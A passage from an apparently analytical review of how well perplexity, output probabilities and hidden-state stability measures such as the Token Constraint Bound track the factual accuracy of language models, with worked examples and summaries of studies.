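Simhi and colleagues mainly asked whether models make confident errors even when they can give the right answer. They took questions from TriviaQA and a similar dataset, Natural Questions, and kept those that a model answered correctly and consistently, both with greedy decoding and in five random samples. They then asked the same questions again after one of two introductions. In the "child" version, someone working on a school project asks for help with the tricky parts. In the "Alice-Bob" version, two students prepare for a hard test that they only need to pass. Where the model now answered wrongly, they measured its certainty by first-token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

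The cutoff for each certainty measure was chosen on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, to minimise the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. In the main results, between 10% and 40% of wrong answers were above the cutoff. Wrong answers from Gemma-2 27B had about the same certainty as those from the smaller 9B version, and sometimes slightly more.

Any score that separates right from wrong answers imperfectly will leave some errors above a cutoff. But the same questions also produced confident errors under both introductions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of questions in both sets of confident errors by the number in either. With certainty measured by first-token probability, the overlap was 27% for Llama on TriviaQA, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the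 same size. Across the six models in this test, the overlaps were between 18% and 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets. Confident errors therefore seem to depend partly on the question, rather than only on noise in the certainty scores.

The child introduction is a more convincing test than the Alice-Bob one. The Alice-Bob text describes Alice as the smarter student, has Bob answer, and recommends guessing, so a wrong answer with high probability could be a good prediction of what Bob would write. The child version has no such character, so its wrong answers look more like ordinary failures.

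Simhi and colleagues also tried to filter out these errors with existing methods based on uncertainty. Each method missed a notable share, and sampling several answers missed the most. Confidence can still be useful, though. If 5% of answers are wrong, and 20% of the wrong answers and 80% of the correct ones are above a confidence cutoff, accepting only the answers above it reduces the error rate from 5% to about 1.3%. A user who treats the accepted answers as certain will still be wrong once in every 77 answers. The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports better results on these errors from a method that uses a trained probe, which is evidence for internal measures.

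The study deliberately excludes cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer and never gives the right one. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) includes these cases by defining a "delusion" as any false answer whose estimated belief score is above a threshold. It finds that delusions are harder to remove than ordinary hallucinations and persist even when the model sees evidence against them.

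### Fluency without facts

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which perplexity and factual accuracy moved in opposite directions. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one training example by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise. The strength of the protection depends on a number ε. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small chance of failure. A smaller ε means stricter privacy, and training without privacy corresponds to an infinite ε.

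The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose original training data contain nothing from after 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 231 on science and 124 on AI that GPT-J could not have seen before. Each fine-tuned model then had to write an article from the title alone. The researchers scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into short claims and calculates the share that a source supports. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, split the text into claims and checked them against the original Wikipedia article.

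| Fine-tuning of GPT-J | FActScore, AI articles (%) | FActScore, science articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| With privacy, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| With privacy, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning with privacy lost much of the gain in accuracy, and the AI articles showed no gain at ε = 8. Yet on many science topics, the articles from the private model with ε = 16 had lower average perplexity than those from the non-private model. Ramesh and colleagues also plotted perplexity against FActScore for every text on the science topics and found that lower perplexity did not predict higher accuracy.

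The false claims were often specific. When asked for an article on AlphaEvolve, an AI system, the private models described a video game and invented details of its gameplay and development. Many false claims recurred in several articles on the same topic. For the science articles, the ratio of recurring supported claims to recurring unsupported ones fell from 1.26 without privacy to 0.88 with ε = 8. This is a problem for defenders who would replace perplexity with agreement among samples, because samples can agree on a false claim.

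The private models' flatter next-token distributions don't necessarily contradict the perplexity result. Flatter distributions normally mean higher perplexity, but the researchers measured flatness on real Wikipedia articles and perplexity on generated ones. A model can be less certain about what a real article will say next and still write easily predicted phrases, especially since the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens.

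Ramesh and colleagues refer only to "model perplexity" and don't specify which model scored the texts, so it is unclear how far their result applies to output perplexity. The result is about confidence if each model scored its own articles, but about how predictable the writing was if one fixed model scored them all.

The drop in accuracy is fairly well supported. Five graduate students rated claims from 30 topics. On topics where both models had done comparatively well, the students gave the private model an average accuracy of 0.43 and the non-private model 0.51. Individual scores from the automatic checker are less reliable, because its verdicts often differed from the students' on whether the source supported a claim.

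The comparison with perplexity doesn't generalise far because it involves one older model, a light form of fine-tuning and an unusual source of noise. On facts that GPT-J had already learned in its original training, privacy made no significant difference. The generated articles were about 80 to 90 words long, and Vashurin and colleagues had already found perplexity to be weak at that length. Still, the study shows that training can make text easier to predict without making it more accurate, so a developer who tracks only perplexity could miss a loss of accuracy.

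### Which words make the perplexity low

A passage can have low perplexity because its facts are predictable or because its grammar and stock phrases are. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) computed perplexity separately for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and found it substantially higher than the overall figure in every condition. The words that carry most of the meaning were therefore harder to predict than the text as a whole. The overall figure averages them with easier words, as the next section explains.

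Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, examined whether a difference in perplexity comes from the words that ought to cause it. One of their tasks contrasts "Andrei approached the person with a green chair", which has two readings, with "Andrei approached the person who had a green chair", which has one. One prompt labels the ambiguous sentence correctly, and a second prompt swaps the labels. A model passes if it gives the correct prompt the lower perplexity. Prins and colleagues then calculated how much of the perplexity difference came from the "pivotal" words, the few on which the ambiguity depends.

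The study covered four base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. In tests of ambiguity, the pivotal words contributed most to the difference and sometimes accounted for all of it. They explained at most half of it on two grammar tasks, such as choosing between "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and on sentences about stereotypes, where the full stop at the end also contributed. A model's pass rate did not correlate with the share its pivotal words explained. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a model preferred the right prompt because of the pivotal words.

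Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues other than the expected linguistic ones, but the evidence allows a milder reading. Changing a word changes which words are likely to follow, so even an ideal model should show some of the difference on later tokens. The researchers also doubt that single words should decide the stereotype task. They scored sentences they supplied, so their results bear on using perplexity to judge a given text, and only indirectly on a model's confidence in its own answers.

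### Repetition

The text with the lowest perplexity is often bland or repetitive. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) showed that searching for the most probable continuation tends to produce such text. A model that has written a sentence twice will usually give a high probability to writing it again. Suppose the ten tokens of a sentence have an average negative log-probability of 1.5, so that its perplexity is 4.5. If the model then repeats the sentence nine times, with a probability of 0.98 for each repeated token, the perplexity of the whole passage falls to 1.18. The repetitions add no information, but if the sentence is false, they make it look more certain.

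*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-13B to measure the perplexity of several continuations of a text. The two lowest scores went to a continuation full of repetitions and a well-formed one with very simple words and structure. The highest went to another well-formed continuation, in which the word "carrot" modified "sound". According to the paper, new words always raise perplexity, particularly in short sentences with little context. Comparing texts by perplexity can therefore favour dull writing over good writing, regardless of whether either is true.

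Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Stability as a Liability*, make the broader claim that stable training itself pushes models towards repetitive text. They start from the fact that the training loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the training texts to the model's distribution, and argue that a model can reach a low loss while concentrating its probability on a small part of the training data.

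This argument is weak, because this form of the divergence heavily penalises a model for neglecting texts that occur in training. If two texts are equally common, a model that gives each a probability of 0.50 has an average loss of 0.69, while a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 2.31. The definition of collapse is also very broad. It requires only that nearly all the probability lie on a small fraction of possible token sequences, which is already true of the training data.

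The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, in two cases, training directly on the output distribution made text predictable without making it better. Meng and colleagues used a training method that directly stabilises statistics of the model's output. They report that the loss fell smoothly, but the text was repetitive and low-entropy across architectures and random seeds. The models trained to raise their self-certainty failed in a similar way.

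Defenders of perplexity can answer that repetition is easy to detect by counting repeated phrases, and that few people would mistake a looping answer for a good one. A simple but well-formed continuation is harder to detect because it has low perplexity and no visible fault.

### Correct answers in many wordings

A wrong answer can score higher than a correct one when the model splits the correct answer's probability among several wordings, as in the "George Washington" example. Suppose a model gives the right answer a total probability of 0.60, divided equally among four wordings, and gives one wording of a wrong answer 0.40. Each correct wording has a probability of only 0.15, so any score based on the probability of a single string ranks the wrong answer higher. If the four wordings begin with different tokens, greedy decoding will also output the wrong answer, and neither that output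 nor its probability will show that the right answer was more probable in total.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* looked for errors of roughly this kind in Qwen and Llama models of 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. At the point where a model commits to an answer, the paper measured the total probability of the tokens that could express the correct answer. In 16% to 47% of the instruction-tuned models' hallucinations, the correct answer had substantial probability. This share rose steadily with model size, which suggests that scaling removes errors caused by missing knowledge faster than errors in which the correct answer had substantial probability.

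However, the right answer can have substantial probability across all its wordings and still be less likely than the wrong one. In that case, the split among wordings didn't cause the error.

These errors also differ from the most confident ones that Simhi and colleagues found. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.35 at the decisive step, no wrong answer can have more than 0.65 there, so the full distribution shows the uncertainty. Semantic entropy should flag many of these cases, though it requires several samples. It would help little when a wrong first token has a probability of 0.95, because all other first tokens together have only 0.05.

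## Why perplexity can favour a wrong output or a worse model

Veličković and colleagues argue that perplexity can mislead even on tasks that involve no facts, because of how the measure works. They prove that a model can fail on a long text while its perplexity stays very low, and they show that the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity.

### One changed bit in a long string

The proof uses a copying task, in which a model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol, such as 01010|, and has to write the same bits again. The model is a decoder-only transformer, the design of most current language models, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. It uses greedy decoding. Suppose it can correctly copy one kind of string at any length, such as a row of zeros, and always gives the correct bit a high probability. Veličković and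 colleagues prove that once the string is long enough, flipping any one of its bits produces a string the model copies wrongly.

The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). For any tolerance ε, there is a threshold δ that depends only on the model. If two prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a share δ of their tokens, then their next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. Because δ does not depend on prompt length, changing a single token other than the last in a long enough prompt changes no next-token probability by more than ε.

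This follows from how attention works. Each attention layer combines information from different positions by computing a weighted average over the tokens so far. The theorem requires compact position embeddings, meaning that the vectors encoding a token's position stay within a fixed range however long the text becomes. This limits how unequal the weights can be. If no token can have more than 50 times the weight of another, one token among 10,000 contributes at most about 0.5% of the average. Tokens near the start have few predecessors, so a change there can strongly affect the next few positions. Pasten and colleagues' main technical contribution is to show that this effect stays limited.

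Suppose a model copies 1,000 zeros, giving each a probability of 0.99, and changing one input bit to 1 shifts no probability by more than 0.01. Given the changed string, the model still assigns 0 a probability of at least 0.98 at every step, so it writes 1,000 zeros and gets one bit wrong. As in the ten-token example, perplexity stays low because it averages over the whole string. If the missing 1 had a probability of 0.001 and every other correct bit had 0.98, the perplexity of the correct string would be 1.03. With the same probabilities, it would be 1.09 for 100 bits and 1.02 for 10,000.

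The published proof has a sign error in its formula for the required string length, but the result still holds when the error is corrected. If the software keeps every probability at or above one in a billion, a single wrong bit adds at most 20.7/N to the log-perplexity of an N-bit string, which is less than 0.01 for strings of more than about 2,100 bits.

Training uses the same average, so one wrong bit also has little effect on learning. Veličković and colleagues conclude that the training signal from the changed string disappears as the strings get longer, and that a model can't learn to copy both the original string and the changed one.

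### The wrong string also has low perplexity

The theorem is about reference perplexity, although at each step the model sees the bits it has already written rather than the correct ones. The same continuity argument also limits output perplexity. Let 1 − γ be the lowest probability the model gave a correct bit when it copied the original string. After the flip, every bit it writes still has a probability of at least 1 − γ − ε, so:

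output perplexity ≤ 1 / (1 − γ − ε)

In the example, this is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, slightly below the perplexity of the correct string. Scoring the output by its least likely token wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because every token the model wrote has a probability of at least 0.98. This case is harder for defenders of output probability than the ten-token example, where the wrong name stood out.

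Sampling several answers may not help either. Veličković and colleagues show that when a model samples its output at random, the chance that it writes anything other than the old string is at most N(γ + ε). For 1,000 bits and a γ + ε of 0.00001, that chance is at most 1%, so ten samples would probably all contain the same mistake. Such confidence is realistic for this task, because a model that copies long strings reliably must give each correct bit a probability much closer to 1 than 0.999. At 0.999, it would copy 1,000 bits without error only 37% of the time.

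### Tests on trained models

The theorem doesn't specify the length at which these failures begin. It also guarantees failure on only a tiny share of strings, since only N of the 2^N possible N-bit strings differ from a given string by one bit. But near-copies can be common in practice, such as two drafts of a contract that differ in one figure.

Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer, which they trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Google's open language model Gemma 3 4B. They compared a row of zeros with a row of zeros ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the models' predictions for the two became more alike, and so did the perplexities. The probability of the final 1 collapsed, while the probability of continuing the zeros mostly stayed high. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the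 end of its reply too early. The results agree with the theory, but transformers' known weakness at counting could explain part of them, since copying the string that ends in a 1 requires knowing when to stop writing zeros.

Pasten and colleagues tested continuity more directly. They had several models continue a row of 190 zeros and 100 versions of that row, each with one randomly chosen symbol changed. None of the models changed its prediction. This is weak evidence of continuity, because 0 is a sensible guess after a row of zeros with one stray symbol.

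Their test on computer code is more informative, because the right answer depends on the change. They gave models 100 pairs of short Python functions that differed in a single token, and asked whether the functions contained a syntax error. Llama 3 8B responded to the difference in 21% of the pairs, and phi-4 in none. Larger Gemma 3 models were more sensitive than smaller ones. A model may also miss a syntax error because it is bad at checking code, so these figures don't show how much of the failure is due to continuity.

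Rotary position embeddings, the kind in common use, satisfy the condition of Pasten and colleagues' theorem. But the theorem doesn't cover models that write out more reasoning steps as the input grows, or models that scale their attention scores with the logarithm of the text's length, which lets attention stay focused on a few tokens in a long text. Pasten and colleagues found that this scaling made models markedly more sensitive to altered symbols.

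### How perplexity trades accuracy for confidence

When each answer is a single token, a mistake isn't averaged with other tokens, and the logarithm can make the penalty very large. A correct token with probability 0.001 adds 6.9 to the log-perplexity of a one-token answer, but only 0.0069 to that of a 1,000-token answer.

Veličković and colleagues study the one-token case with a simple model of yes-or-no questions. A system answers a share a of the questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer the probability 1 − γ. When it is wrong, the correct answer therefore has probability γ. The log-perplexity of the correct answers is:

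L = −a · log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) · log γ

Suppose one model is 90% accurate with 60% confidence, and another is 77% accurate with 80% confidence. Their log-perplexities are:

0.90 × 0.511 + 0.10 × 0.916 = 0.551

0.77 × 0.223 + 0.23 × 1.609 = 0.542

Perplexity prefers the second model, although it makes more than twice as many mistakes. Setting the two log-perplexities equal gives the accuracy a′ that a model needs in order to match an old log-perplexity L when its confidence is 1 − γ′:

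a′ = (L + log γ′) / (log γ′ − log(1 − γ′))

At 80% confidence, about 76.3% accuracy is enough to match the 90% accurate model.

The opposite can happen when a model is too confident. A model that guesses at random with 60% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.714. A model that is 75% accurate with 95% confidence has 0.787, so the random guesser gets the better score. The more accurate model would need to be about 77.5% accurate to match it. As confidence approaches 100%, the required accuracy also approaches 100%.

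The formula splits into a minimum value and a penalty. Log-perplexity, like the training loss, is at its minimum when confidence equals accuracy. Any mismatch adds the penalty, which is the KL divergence between accuracy and confidence. The table shows both parts, rounded to three decimals.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity | Lowest possible at this accuracy | Penalty for mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
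| 90% | 60% | 0.551 | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| 77% | 80% | 0.542 | 0.539 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 95% | 0.787 | 0.562 | 0.225 |

Both wrong choices come from the mismatch penalty. If all four models were calibrated, perplexity would rank them by accuracy. The penalty is fair if people will use the probabilities, for example to decide which answers to check, because a model that is right 90% of the time but reports 60% gives poor probabilities. It doesn't help someone who wants the model with the most correct answers, which is the choice that concerns Veličković and colleagues. Rescaling each model's confidence to match its accuracy would remove the problem, but this requires marked answers, and anyone who has those can compare accuracy directly.

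### Parity on longer strings

Veličković and colleagues looked for this kind of wrong choice in a real training run. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The rule is simple, but changing any bit reverses the answer, which makes the task hard for transformers on long strings.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a copy every 100 steps. They then compared each copy's log-perplexity with its micro-F1 score, which equals accuracy when each example has exactly one label. On new strings of the lengths seen in training, the correlation was −0.94, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy at that length had one of the highest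 perplexities and was also among the most confident, as measured by entropy.

The trade-off formula can explain this. At 50% accuracy, raising confidence from 60% to 95% increases log-perplexity from 0.71 to 1.52 without changing the number of correct answers. If the copies were all close to guessing on the longer strings, their perplexity would mostly reflect their confidence, and the differences in accuracy might be small and partly due to chance. The experiment shows that perplexity can stop tracking accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. But it covers only one task and about 50 copies from a single run, so it can't show how often this happens with large language models.

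### Averaging over the wrong tokens

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, attribute perplexity's failures to the choice of tokens in the average rather than to the logarithmic penalty. They study how well models use long documents, which developers often check by measuring perplexity on long texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity predicts performance well on short texts but much less well on long ones. An earlier paper, *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, suggested that perplexity may mostly measure how well a model uses nearby words.

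Fang and colleagues first tested two models on LongEval, where the model must report a number stored on a particular line of a long prompt. Most of the expected reply repeats words from the question, and only the number depends on the distant line. Across prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the perplexity of the number closely tracked accuracy, while the perplexity of the remaining tokens had almost no relation to it.

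Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked. Fang and colleagues therefore propose LongPPL, which finds them with a separate evaluator model. For each token, the evaluator computes the probability once with the whole preceding text and once with only the most recent part, 4,096 tokens in the main experiments:

gain = log p(token | whole text) − log p(token | recent text)

LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on only the tokens whose gain is above 2 and whose log-probability given the whole text is above −2. These tokens are at least 7.4 times as likely given the whole text as given only the recent text, and the whole text gives them a probability of at least 0.135. For example, a name last mentioned 20,000 tokens earlier might have a probability of 0.02 given the recent text and 0.80 given the whole text. Its gain would be 3.7, so LongPPL would include it.

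Fang and colleagues computed both measures on 50 government reports and compared them with various models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL, evaluator Qwen2-72B | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, evaluator Llama-3.1-8B | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

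The important tokens are rare, which helps explain the difference. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used a similar method on 10,000 long documents and selected only 1.42% of the tokens. If a model's probability for each of those tokens fell from 0.9 to 0.1, perplexity over the whole text would rise by only about 3%. Small differences in how well two models predict ordinary wording could easily outweigh that.

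Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, varying mainly the design of the attention layers, and then extended all of them to longer texts in the same way. Scores on HELMET, another long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 with 32,000-token inputs. Training loss during the extension accounted for only 6% of the variation in these scores, and perplexity before the extension accounted for at most 39%, depending on the kind of text. The paper's LongPPL values, measured after the extension, have a correlation of −0.81 with the HELMET scores, which corresponds to about 65% of the variation. This correlation is weaker than the best ones in the original LongPPL paper, but it supports the same conclusion.

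Plain perplexity responds to long context in some settings. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that perplexity on 64,000-token texts fell steadily as one model, Hunyuan-A13B, received more long-context training. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the available context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings. These results are compatible with LongPPL, because many tokens can become slightly easier to predict while a few become much easier. Perplexity may therefore be adequate for tracking one model through training but less so for comparing different models.

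LongPPL needs a capable evaluator, and Fang and colleagues found that it could not distinguish models' long-context abilities when each model chose its own tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL values are often unstable for texts with fewer than ten selected tokens. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that plain perplexity was a better predictor than LongPPL on short reasoning chains, with a rank correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.60–0.62.

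Fang and colleagues also applied their explanation to training. Their loss function, LongCE, gives tokens up to five times the usual weight if distant text makes them more likely. In one experiment with Llama-2-7B, LongEval accuracy after 200 training steps was 46% with LongCE and 24% with the standard loss. LongCE also helped in nearly all the other settings. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, also suspect that weighting all tokens equally in training contributes to models' poor use of long texts.

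Averaging explains the copying failure and much of the long-context evidence, and Veličković and colleagues accept this part of Fang and colleagues' explanation. Averaging can't explain the yes-or-no cases, where each answer has only one token. Those failures come from combining the logarithmic penalty with poorly calibrated confidence, and scoring different tokens would not fix them. LongPPL might also miss the copying error, because it would count the flipped bit only if the evaluator gave that bit a probability of at least 0.135, and an evaluator with the same weakness would not.

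### From bit strings to factual questions

The copying theorem hardly applies to short factual questions. Replacing "Australia" with "Austria" in a question about capitals changes a large share of the prompt, so continuity gives no reason to expect the same answer. The model must also recall the capital from training, whereas in a copying task the answer is in the prompt. The theorem is more relevant to questions about long documents where the answer depends on one figure or the word "not". Even there, its limits may not matter at the lengths people use. On RULER, which tests whether models can find small items in long texts, the best of Bertsch and colleagues' models scored 68 out of 100 with 32,000-token inputs.

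The trade-off between accuracy and confidence applies whenever models are compared on questions with a fixed set of answers, including factual questions. But the formula assumes that a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, which fixes the AUROC of its confidence at 0.5. The formula therefore can't show whether a real model's more confident answers are more often correct. Tests by Aichberger and colleagues, among others, suggest that they often are.

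The formula shows why output perplexity is a poor way to choose between models. If a model always answers with confidence 1 − γ, its output perplexity is 1/(1 − γ), whatever its accuracy. The model with 75% accuracy and 95% confidence has an output perplexity of 1.05, while the one with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has 1.67.

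## The case for internal measures: how far a prediction is from changing

An answer can be fragile as well as wrong. If a slight disturbance inside a model would change its next token, a user might get a different answer after changing only the layout of the prompt. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which minor formatting changes changed accuracy by up to 76%. They argue that output probabilities don't show which predictions are likely to change, because softmax can mask a fragile hidden state.

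*How Stable Is the Next Token?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) introduces the Token Constraint Bound (δ_TCB), which measures how far the last hidden state can move before the prediction changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect a good prompt to make the right answer more likely and the hidden state more stable. The formula for δ_TCB is simple enough to check by hand, which makes it a good test of the claim that internal measures provide information that output probabilities don't.

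### How the bound works

Suppose something shifts the last hidden state h by a small vector Δh. The logit of token i then changes by wᵢ · Δh. Because the probabilities must still add up to one, a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, with each token weighted by its probability. For small shifts:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (wᵢ − μ) · Δh, where μ = Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ

The vector μ is the probability-weighted average of the output embeddings. When one token has nearly all the probability, μ lies very close to that token's embedding.

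The vectors pᵢ(wᵢ − μ) form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian, which contains the rate at which each probability changes with each number in h. Squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root gives the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. For small shifts, the Euclidean distance between the old and new lists of probabilities is at most this norm times the length of Δh. If that distance may not exceed a tolerance ε, the permitted length of the shift is:

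δ_TCB = ε / √( Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖² )

The double bars denote the length of a vector. A token adds a lot to the sum, and so lowers δ_TCB, if it has a substantial probability and its embedding is far from μ. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 in all their experiments because they were interested in relative values and ε scales every δ_TCB equally.

The formula for δ_TCB depends on the hidden state h only through the probabilities, so anyone who has the full list of probabilities and the output embeddings can calculate it without h. Compared with entropy or perplexity, δ_TCB adds information about how far apart the tokens' embeddings are.

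To confirm that these distances matter, Liu and colleagues took questions from MMLU and moved the embeddings of the top token's ten most likely competitors either halfway towards the top token's embedding or the same distance away from it. They then recalculated δ_TCB with the original probabilities. For 90% of the prompts, δ_TCB rose when the competitors moved closer and fell when they moved away, as they had predicted. The share was 95% for prompts with an effective vocabulary below 20 and 80% for those above 100. This confirms a property of the formula rather than of the model, because moving the embeddings in a working model would also change the logits. They also did not test here whether any prediction would withstand a shift.

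### High values for certainty and for indecision

Consider two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, whose embeddings are a distance d apart. The average μ lies on the line between them, at a distance of (1 − p)d from the first and pd from the second. Each token therefore adds p²(1 − p)²d² to the sum, which gives:

δ_TCB = ε / (√2 · p(1 − p) · d)

With ε and d both equal to 1, δ_TCB is 2.8 when p is 0.5, 7.9 when p is 0.9 and 71 when p is 0.99. More certain predictions get higher values, as expected of a measure of stability.

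But δ_TCB also rises when the probability is spread over many tokens. If 1,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.001, and each embedding is a distance of 1 from μ, δ_TCB is about 32. If only two tokens share the probability, the more likely one must have a probability of about 0.977 to give the same value. A high δ_TCB can therefore mean that one token has nearly all the probability or that many tokens each have a little.

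This happens because the measure uses Euclidean distance. If 500 of the 1,000 tokens doubled their probability and the other 500 fell to zero, half the probability would have moved, but the Euclidean change would be only 0.03 because each individual change is small. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) instead measures changes in a prediction with the KL divergence. For small shifts, this is about half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by token probability. Averaged over all directions of Δh, it depends on the sum of pᵢ‖wᵢ − μ‖², where the Euclidean measure has pᵢ² instead of pᵢ. That sum is 0.01 for the two-token prediction at 0.99 and 1 for the flat one, so the flat prediction is 100 times as sensitive by this measure.

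Liu and colleagues' own theory also predicts high δ_TCB for flat distributions. They treat the output embeddings as random vectors of similar length and derive that δ_TCB grows with the square root of the effective vocabulary when many tokens are plausible. Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, the model in their main experiments, match this prediction. They compared 309 varied MMLU prompts with 360 prompts they had modified to make the model more confident.

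| Correlation of δ_TCB with | Varied prompts | Confident prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Effective vocabulary | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Logit margin | −0.40 | 0.62 |

On the varied prompts, effective vocabulary accounted for about 90% of the variation in δ_TCB, and a higher δ_TCB usually meant a less certain prediction. On the confident prompts, it tended to mean that the top token was further ahead. Liu and colleagues present this as two regimes with different sources of stability. A user therefore needs to know how confident the model is before interpreting a δ_TCB value.

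Another of their experiments has a similar problem. They wrote 16 opening texts that differed in meaning from a target opening by varying amounts, and measured δ_TCB at the first token the model generated after each. Semantic distance from the target explained 91% of the variation in δ_TCB, which rose by about 0.5 for every 0.1 of distance. They take this as evidence that δ_TCB reflects how well a prompt fits its purpose. However, δ_TCB was higher for less related openings, the opposite of what their hypothesis about good prompts suggests, possibly because an unrelated opening leaves more continuations plausible, which flattens the distribution.

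### Whether a confident prediction can be unstable

Liu and colleagues object to output probability mainly because a prediction can be confident but unstable. In their conceptual example, a model names cement as the main ingredient of concrete with a probability of 0.95 and a logit margin of 5.0, but its δ_TCB is only 1.8. The δ_TCB formula implies that such a case would have to be unusual.

Let p be the top token's probability and D the largest distance between any two output embeddings. The top token's embedding is at most (1 − p)D from μ, because only the other tokens, with a total probability of 1 − p, pull the average away from it. Every other embedding is at most D from μ, and the squares of the other probabilities add up to at most (1 − p)². The sum in the formula is therefore at most:

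p²(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)²D² ≤ 2(1 − p)²D²

This gives a minimum value for δ_TCB:

δ_TCB ≥ ε / (√2 · (1 − p) · D)

When the probability is 0.95 and ε is 1, the minimum is 14.1/D, so a δ_TCB of 1.8 requires a D of nearly 8.

The paper's measured values suggest shorter distances. For the most extreme prediction, with a δ_TCB of 49,450 and a logit margin of 11.29, the two-token formula gives a distance of about 1.1. For seven other predictions on versions of the same question, it gives 0.4 to 0.8. This is only a rough check, since more than two tokens share the probability in some of these predictions, and other embeddings in the vocabulary may be much further apart. But if D were 1, every token with a probability of 0.95 would have a δ_TCB of at least 14.

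Confident predictions can differ in stability. With two tokens, halving the distance between their embeddings doubles δ_TCB. But raising the top probability from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies δ_TCB by nine, so only large differences in distance would outweigh differences in probability.

Embedding distances matter more in the opposite case, where a prediction is uncertain but stable. A hypothetical model asked which of four animals is a common pet gives "Dog" a probability of 0.5 and "Ant" 0.3. If the two words had almost identical output embeddings, any shift in the hidden state would change their logits by almost the same amount. "Dog" would therefore stay ahead, which the probabilities alone wouldn't show.

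### Choosing prompts by δ_TCB

The best practical evidence for δ_TCB comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues revised prompts to raise both accuracy and δ_TCB. They selected questions on which the model's accuracy was low or variable, or its δ_TCB was low, and then revised the instructions and solved examples. For comparison, they chose other prompts by the reference perplexity of the target answer. They measured worst-case accuracy by making small changes to the prompts, such as paraphrasing a question, replacing a word with a synonym or reordering the examples.

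| Prompts | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Mean δ_TCB | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.25 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Chosen by perplexity | 0.70 | 0.40 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Chosen by accuracy and δ_TCB | 0.72 | 0.65 | 35.8 | 2.4 |

The prompts chosen with δ_TCB had almost the same ordinary accuracy as those chosen by perplexity but were much more robust, despite their higher perplexity. If this result holds up, it would be a good reason to use δ_TCB. But the paper doesn't name the benchmark behind these figures or give the number of questions or a margin of error. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the δ_TCB method used accuracy directly, while the perplexity method used only the probability of the target answer. A third set of prompts, revised for accuracy alone, would have shown how much δ_TCB contributed.

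In a larger results table that separates MMLU from GSM8K, the revised prompts had higher mean δ_TCB and worst-case accuracy than the original ones in every group of questions. On the ambiguous MMLU questions, for example, mean δ_TCB rose from 1,983 to 2,734 and worst-case accuracy from 15% to 30%.

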